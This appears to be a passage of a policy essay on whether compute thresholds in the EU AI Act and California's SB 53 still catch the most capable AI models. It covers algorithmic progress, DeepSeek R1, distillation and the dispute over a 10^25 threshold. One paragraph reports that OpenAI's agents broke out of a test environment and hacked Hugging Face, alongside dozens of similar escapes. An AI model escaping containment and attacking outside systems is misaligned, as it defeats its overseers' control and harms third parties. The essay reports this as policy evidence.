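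The number of users is a good guide to how many people an accident could affect. The AI Act already uses it as one criterion, presuming a high impact on the EU market once a model has 10,000 registered business users. But user numbers don't help assess a model that someone steals before release. Heim and Koessler think estimating risk directly would be ideal for deciding which safeguards a model needs, but the methods are still immature and take a lot of work.

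### Whether to raise or lower the threshold

Better algorithms can give a regulator reasons both to lower a compute threshold and to keep or raise it. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10^25 operations, which cost $7 million, and researchers then halve the compute it requires. To keep catching models with that ability, the regulator must lower the threshold to 5 × 10^24 operations. But the lower threshold would also cover developers with only $3.5 million to spend, including start-ups and academics, and give the regulator more models to supervise. Keeping the threshold where it is or raising it would spare these developers, but some models with the same ability would go unexamined. Heim and Koessler call this a possible "regulatory dilemma".

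Heim and Koessler attribute both sides of the problem to better algorithms, which is not quite right. Better algorithms do not make 10^25 operations cheaper, so most of the new burden appears only if the regulator lowers the threshold. More developers cross a fixed threshold because chips get cheaper. Heim and Koessler recognise this effect separately and add that cheaper chips do not make a model of a given size more dangerous. A regulator that raises the threshold just to reduce its workload therefore accepts more risk.

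Nobody can say with confidence how fast the workload will grow. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. Erben and colleagues give intervals ranging from 25 to 2,007 for the number of models above 10^25 between August 2025 and August 2026.

Heim and Koessler do not think a threshold has to fall as fast as algorithms improve. Defences may improve too, and a model that can find software flaws may help the people fixing them more than the people exploiting them. Regulators will also learn which models are harmless, so if they set the first threshold low out of caution, they can raise it later. All of this depends on society adapting in time, and Heim and Koessler say that if society doesn't, a threshold below the frontier might make sense. They recommend that the US government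 review its threshold at least every couple of months.

Whether to raise or lower the threshold over time depends on its purpose. A regulator that wants to see new dangers as early as possible needs to cover only the largest models, so it can raise the threshold as they grow. A regulator that wants to control every model with a given ability has to lower it. Heim and Koessler consider models beyond the current frontier the most important to include. They read the AI Act in a similar way, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with "the most advanced" models and gives no date for the comparison.

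### The reply to Hooker and the 2025 study

Heim and Koessler start their paper by answering Hooker, who they say misdescribes both the function of compute thresholds and the laws that use them. Their criticism is partly fair, because Hooker often judges the thresholds as if they were meant to mark where danger begins. But the executive order mainly required companies to report, and under the AI Act developers can contest the presumption and the Commission can change the threshold.

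But Hooker also called the thresholds precautionary, and Article 55 requires more than paperwork from providers of models above the European threshold. Explaining a filter's purpose also doesn't show that it works. A threshold fails as a filter if dangerous models can stay below it, and much of Hooker's evidence concerns that possibility. Heim and Koessler's answer depends on their forecast that better algorithms and post-training would weaken the link between compute and capability only gradually.

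The two sides agree on more than their exchange suggests. Hooker was one of the many co-authors of *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), which Heim cites for the connection between compute, capability and risk. Neither side wants regulators to rely on compute alone, and both accept thresholds that change over time. They disagree about when to use other evidence. Hooker would include capability tests in the index used to select models, while Heim and Koessler would run them only on models already selected by compute.

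Heim narrowed the gap in his next major contribution, a 2025 study written with Erben and two others for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. The study cautions that its authors do not necessarily agree with every claim. It recommends raising the European threshold to 10^26 and using it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which resolves the dilemma in favour of monitoring the frontier. When an ability spreads to smaller models, the study recommends relying mainly on other legal tools, such as designation under Article 51(1)(b), and lowering the threshold only as a last resort.

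The advice on which compute to count also changed. In April 2024 Heim wanted to count only pre-training, partly because developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly. The 2025 study counts all computation that directly contributes to updating the final model's parameters, unless a specific exclusion applies. Developers had begun to use much more compute for post-training. By the study's estimates, supervised fine-tuning added only about 1% to the pre-training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, whereas post-training took roughly 20% of the total for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025. Erben and colleagues admit that they probably would not have anticipated this shift a year earlier.

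In their reply to Hooker, Heim and Koessler accept that several of her concerns are valid and that smaller models will reach abilities that once took more compute. She calls the thresholds arbitrary, and they answer that a regulator can choose how many leading models it wants to examine and set the number accordingly. This gives the threshold a clear rationale, but one based on the regulator's capacity rather than on evidence of where danger starts. They also suggest that regulators could combine a varied set of benchmarks into a single score and use it alongside compute, which is similar to Hooker's index.

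The study leaves out the computation used when people run a finished model, because it considers thresholds for developers the wrong tool for it. *Beyond Training* (September 2026) likewise considers compute thresholds a useful "pre-screen" at the training stage but finds that they do not govern what happens to a model afterwards.

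## Whether the thresholds still catch the most capable models

Heim and Koessler's defence depends on their forecast that better algorithms and post-training would weaken the link between compute and risk gradually, so that regulators could keep up. Hooker thought the link was already failing. Her best examples in 2024 were pairs of models that were both below the legal thresholds, so they couldn't show whether the thresholds still caught the most capable models. The evidence since then is more direct, and much of it supports her view.

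### Better algorithms

Suppose the training compute needed for some ability falls by a factor of r each year. The number of years until the ability needs only a tenth as much is

t = log 10 / log r

If r is 3, t is about 2.1 years. An ability that first appears in a model trained with 10^26 operations would need less than 10^25 operations about two years later, so a new model with that ability could stay below both the American and European thresholds.

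The threefold figure is close to the main published estimate. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of five to 14 months. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested particular innovations by training small models with and without them. It could explain a gain of about 6,930-fold over the period, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold. Most of the explained gain came from the switch to transformers, which help large models more than small ones.

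The last column below applies each rate to the 3.1 years since the October 2023 executive order. The second row spreads the 6,930-fold gain evenly over 11 years, which is a simplification.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a tenfold fall | Compute needed in December 2026 for an ability that took 10^26 in October 2023 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 1.8-fold | 3.9 years | 1.6 × 10^25 |
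| Gundlach and colleagues, spread evenly | 2.2-fold | 2.9 years | 8 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 2.8-fold | 2.2 years | 4 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 5.3-fold | 1.4 years | 6 × 10^23 |

Only the slowest rate keeps the compute needed for the ability above the European threshold. These rates come from data that end in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length, so they probably understate recent progress on tasks that benefit from reasoning. They may overstate progress for a developer with a small budget, given Gundlach and colleagues' findings about scale.

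Heim and Koessler reasonably reply that the leading companies use the better algorithms too. If the largest training runs always produce new abilities first, a threshold set just below those runs will catch the first models that have them, even if smaller developers match those models two years later.

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some at the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations. His statement gave regulators a reason to doubt that the thresholds still catch the most capable models. McCandlish is not a sceptic about compute, since he co-wrote the 2020 paper that set out scaling laws for language models.

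His statement creates a problem for the three American state laws. Under the definitions reproduced in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, a model at or below 10^26 is not a "frontier model". Anthropic would still be a "frontier developer" if it had trained, or started to train, even one model above the threshold, so it could still have to provide the state with a safety framework. But it would not have to provide a transparency report for any model below the threshold. The European threshold would cover any of these models that used more than 10^25, but McCandlish gave only an upper limit, so his statement doesn't show whether any did.

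Anthropic gives no figures for individual models, and its statement supports a lower threshold that the company itself has proposed. But Anthropic is also admitting that its own products fall outside existing rules, which makes the statement more credible than a similar remark about a competitor.

### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

Hooker and her critics cite the same estimate of how much post-training improves models. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated that matching the improvement from a single cheaper technique, such as fine-tuning or giving a model tools, would typically take five to 20 times as much training compute. Hooker concludes that a threshold misses these gains. Heim and Koessler would count only the first training run and set the threshold low enough to leave a safety margin.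 If a regulator feared an ability that appears at 10^26 operations without post-training, a fivefold margin would put the threshold at 2 × 10^25 and a twentyfold margin at 5 × 10^24.

A margin like that works only while the gains stay within the expected range. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, shows how large they can be. DeepSeek built it on the same base model as DeepSeek-V3, whose pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Erben and colleagues estimate that post-training made up roughly 20% of R1's total, which would put the total at about 4.1 × 10^24. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that V3 solved 39.2% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, and R1 solved 79.8%. GPT-4o solved 9.3%, although *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* puts its training compute at 3.8 × 10^25, roughly nine times R1's.

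So R1, a model below the European threshold, far outscored one well above it, a comparison missing from Hooker's essay. Even Heim and Koessler's margin, at its most cautious, would not have caught R1. But R1's kind of training works unusually well for mathematics, because a computer can check the answers and reward the correct ones, so the comparison exaggerates R1's advantage on other tasks. The same training improves larger models once their developers adopt it.

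Counting the reinforcement learning would have made little difference in this case, since it added only about a quarter to the pre-training compute, even though the score doubled. It matters more for other models. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it reported using about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. Counting only pre-training would miss half the total for such a model, so Heim was right to drop that advice in his later study with Erben and colleagues.

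Extra computation at the time of answering escapes every existing threshold. DeepSeek had an experimental version of R1 answer each competition problem 64 times and took the most common answer, which raised the score from 71.0% to 86.7%. Its training compute stayed the same. At an assumed 10,000 tokens per answer, and two operations per active parameter per token, the 64 answers would take

2 × 37 billion × 640,000 ≈ 4.7 × 10^16 FLOP

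That is about a hundred-millionth of the compute used to train R1. Someone with one hard and dangerous question could easily obtain that much. But the need for chips still limits who can run thousands of agents for weeks.

*Beyond Training* suggests that a model trained with 10^24 operations might use repeated sampling or longer reasoning to match an ability that otherwise takes 10^26. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but both methods can improve a model's performance. Heim and Koessler's best reply is that a developer cannot know before training how much computation each future user will buy, so a rule about training is the wrong place to address that computation.

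Regulators therefore need some other rule. *Beyond Training* rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting the use of finished models, and finds that 15 rely on technology that companies already sell. One person assigned the ratings, and a second checked seven of them. None of the 20 is adequate against a highly capable state running its own copy of the model, and anyone who can fine-tune a model can remove the safeguards inside it. These measures could therefore cover models that a company runs on its own servers, but would be much less effective for models that people download.

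### Distilled and small models

DeepSeek also showed that a smaller model can learn to reason from a larger model's output with little extra compute. It fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning that R1 had produced. The fine-tuned model solved 72.6% of the same competition problems, while a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained directly with reinforcement learning solved only 47.0%. Alibaba had trained the underlying model on about 18 trillion tokens, so the six-times formula gives roughly 3.5 × 10^24 operations, and the fine-tuning added very little.

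Defenders of thresholds have a partial answer: a student model needs a teacher, and if the teacher is above the threshold, the regulator can examine its abilities before smaller copies spread. In this case, however, the teacher was also below the threshold. Distillation is also only one of several ways to make a capable smaller model. The Center for Data Innovation adds pruning, which removes parts of a network, and quantization, which stores its numbers with fewer digits. Both reduce the computing resources needed to run an existing model while keeping much of its behaviour.

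Regulators get more warning the further small models trail the frontier. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (2025) found that the best open models able to run on a single gaming graphics card matched the frontier models of six to 12 months earlier. These models have to be small to fit on one card, but not all open models are small (Llama 3.1 405B is above the European threshold).

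General test scores do not show whether small models are dangerous. Before releasing its open model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned a copy to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The copy still did worse than the company's o3 model, which OpenAI rated below its "High" danger level. OpenAI reported 2.1 million chip-hours of training for gpt-oss-120b, or about 3 × 10^24 operations if the chips ran at 40% of their top speed.

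That test is reassuring, but only about one model in 2025. A month earlier, OpenAI had begun treating a larger system, ChatGPT agent, as "High" in biology as a precaution. If dangerous skills spread as fast as general ones, models that run on a gaming card would have reached the same level between January and July 2026. They may take longer, since small models store fewer specialised facts. In a finding reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, California's legislature accepted that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might later pose catastrophic risk and require new legislation.

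### Harmless models above the threshold

A filter can also fail by selecting too many models. Grok 3 became the first known model above 10^26 in February 2025, according to the Center for Data Innovation, which calls the likely growth in numbers a departure from the threshold's original purpose. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives these figures:

| | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---:|---:|
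| Publicly available models, April 2025 | about 30 | 2 |
| Forecast for the end of 2028, 90% interval | 103–306 | 45–148 |

The forecast assumes that the world's AI computing grows about 4.1-fold a year and that developers spend 30 to 40% of it on training models they release. It then divides that compute among large and small models in the same pattern as in 2017 to 2023. The underlying database includes only notable models, which lowers the forecast. McCandlish's statement suggests the forecast may instead be too high, because fewer models need to cross the threshold if companies can reach the frontier with less than 10^26.

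A regulator would not have to supervise every model in the count. The EU, for example, would not supervise a model available only in China. But companies that modify large models could add to the EU's work.

A relative threshold, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, would keep the number of covered models steady. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects a median of 14 to 16 new models a year between 2025 and 2028 under such a rule, with a 90% interval of six to 35. But the threshold would rise with the largest run. If one company trained a model with 10^27 operations, the threshold would move to 10^26, and the Claude models that McCandlish described would fall below it. A relative threshold would therefore reduce the regulator's workload but miss some of the models it most needs to see.

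### California's two reviews

In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, the company that ran the leaderboard Hooker used. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported the state's position that the incident did not meet SB 53's "reporting threshold". That phrase may not refer to compute, because SB 53 also limits reporting by the kind of harm, and it counts loss of control over a frontier model only if it causes death or bodily injury. The incident is therefore weak evidence against the 10^26 figure, but it shows that a model can cause a serious incident without triggering a report. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, afterwards asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

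Governor Gavin Newsom responded with *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which cites AI agents defeating companies' security protocols. The state's Government Operations Agency prepared the resulting review with advice from four outside experts, and it appeared on 18 November. The press release announcing it, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), refers to dozens of incidents in which models escaped testing and exploited flaws on outside platforms. That description fits the Hugging Face hack.

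The review recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It also proposes wider incident reporting, emergency shutdown powers and limits on AI systems that design their own successors. These baseline standards would not depend on the 10^26 threshold, but the state would still need a way to decide which models should get the most expensive tests. Heim and Koessler would use compute for this.

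In a separate review, due by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definition of a frontier model. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. Heim and Koessler praise compute for the same three qualities, so these criteria favour keeping some form of compute threshold.

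The department can only advise. An earlier draft of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, but legislators removed that power, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. California's threshold will therefore change only if the legislature acts, whereas the Commission can amend the European one. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that the next governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to start working with legislators in January on the November recommendations.

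### The fight over 10^25

Anthropic has proposed a federal threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers, a tenth of the figure in the state laws. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The next day, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quoted a post on X by David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration. Sacks wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

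Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, arguing that 10^25 is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 operations used to train leading models, and that large laboratories could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

Sacks's point about cost is sound but limited. In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that a run of 10^25 operations would cost about $7 million, and DeepSeek's reported costs for V3 imply about $17 million for a run of that size. Well-funded start-ups could afford either. Whether they would have any legal duties depends on how the law defines a large developer. Under a revenue test like California's, a start-up with $20 million in annual revenue would be exempt from the heavier duties however much compute it used. Sacks's objection is therefore strong against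 a 10^25 threshold that applies to everyone, but much weaker against one with a high revenue floor.

Both sides have something to gain. Sacks is a venture capitalist whose firm invests in start-ups, and he served an administration that revoked the first federal threshold. Anthropic listed its shares in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, according to Hashim and colleagues. They also quote an open letter accusing the company of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". A company of that size can pay for audits that would strain a smaller rival. But The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that safety advocates called Anthropic's draft weaker than the main bill before Congress, so the company was not simply asking for the strictest rules.

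Sacks and McCandlish also seem to differ on how much compute frontier models take to train. If leading models take about 10^27 operations, a threshold of 10^26 is already a tenth of that, and there is little reason to lower it. But if some frontier models take less than 10^26, that threshold misses them. Both men could be right if other companies use far more compute than Anthropic, or if Sacks meant the largest models and McCandlish included smaller ones distilled from them. They may also be counting different things, such as the first training run alone or all training. Outsiders cannot tell without published totals for each model, and the case for lowering the threshold to 10^25 depends heavily on how much compute these models use.

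### Regulating companies instead of models

Some proposals avoid the problem by basing rules on the developer's size. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan suggest basing duties on characteristics of the company, such as its annual spending on AI research and development. They argue that many of the risks come from how a company conducts its research, secures its systems and uses its models internally, and that rules about individual models handle those risks badly. Ball has since joined OpenAI, which such a rule would cover.

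A proposed ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, shows what the triggers might look like. They include a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, more than $500 million a year in AI research spending or AI revenue, more than 500 AI employees, and training compute above 10^26. To be covered, a company must also develop or control systems with frontier capabilities, so someone would still have to assess the models.

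The Keeping Human Control of AI Act, a narrower bill introduced in California in December 2026, would limit the share of computing power that the largest laboratories can devote to self-improving AI and require monthly safety reports with independent verification. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* reports that the bill targets the five fastest-moving laboratories. This fixes the number of companies covered, but the state would need a reliable way to measure which ones are moving fastest.

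Company-based rules would have covered every Claude model of 2026, however little compute each one used. Developers also find it harder to hide revenue and staff than to choose a favourable way of counting operations. But these rules could miss a small company with a very capable model. DeepSeek estimated the cost of renting the chips to train V3 at about $5.6 million, so a spending threshold of $500 million would cover a similar company only if its other expenses took it over the limit. Legislators could add a compute threshold to catch such companies, but R1 would have stayed below any threshold now in force.
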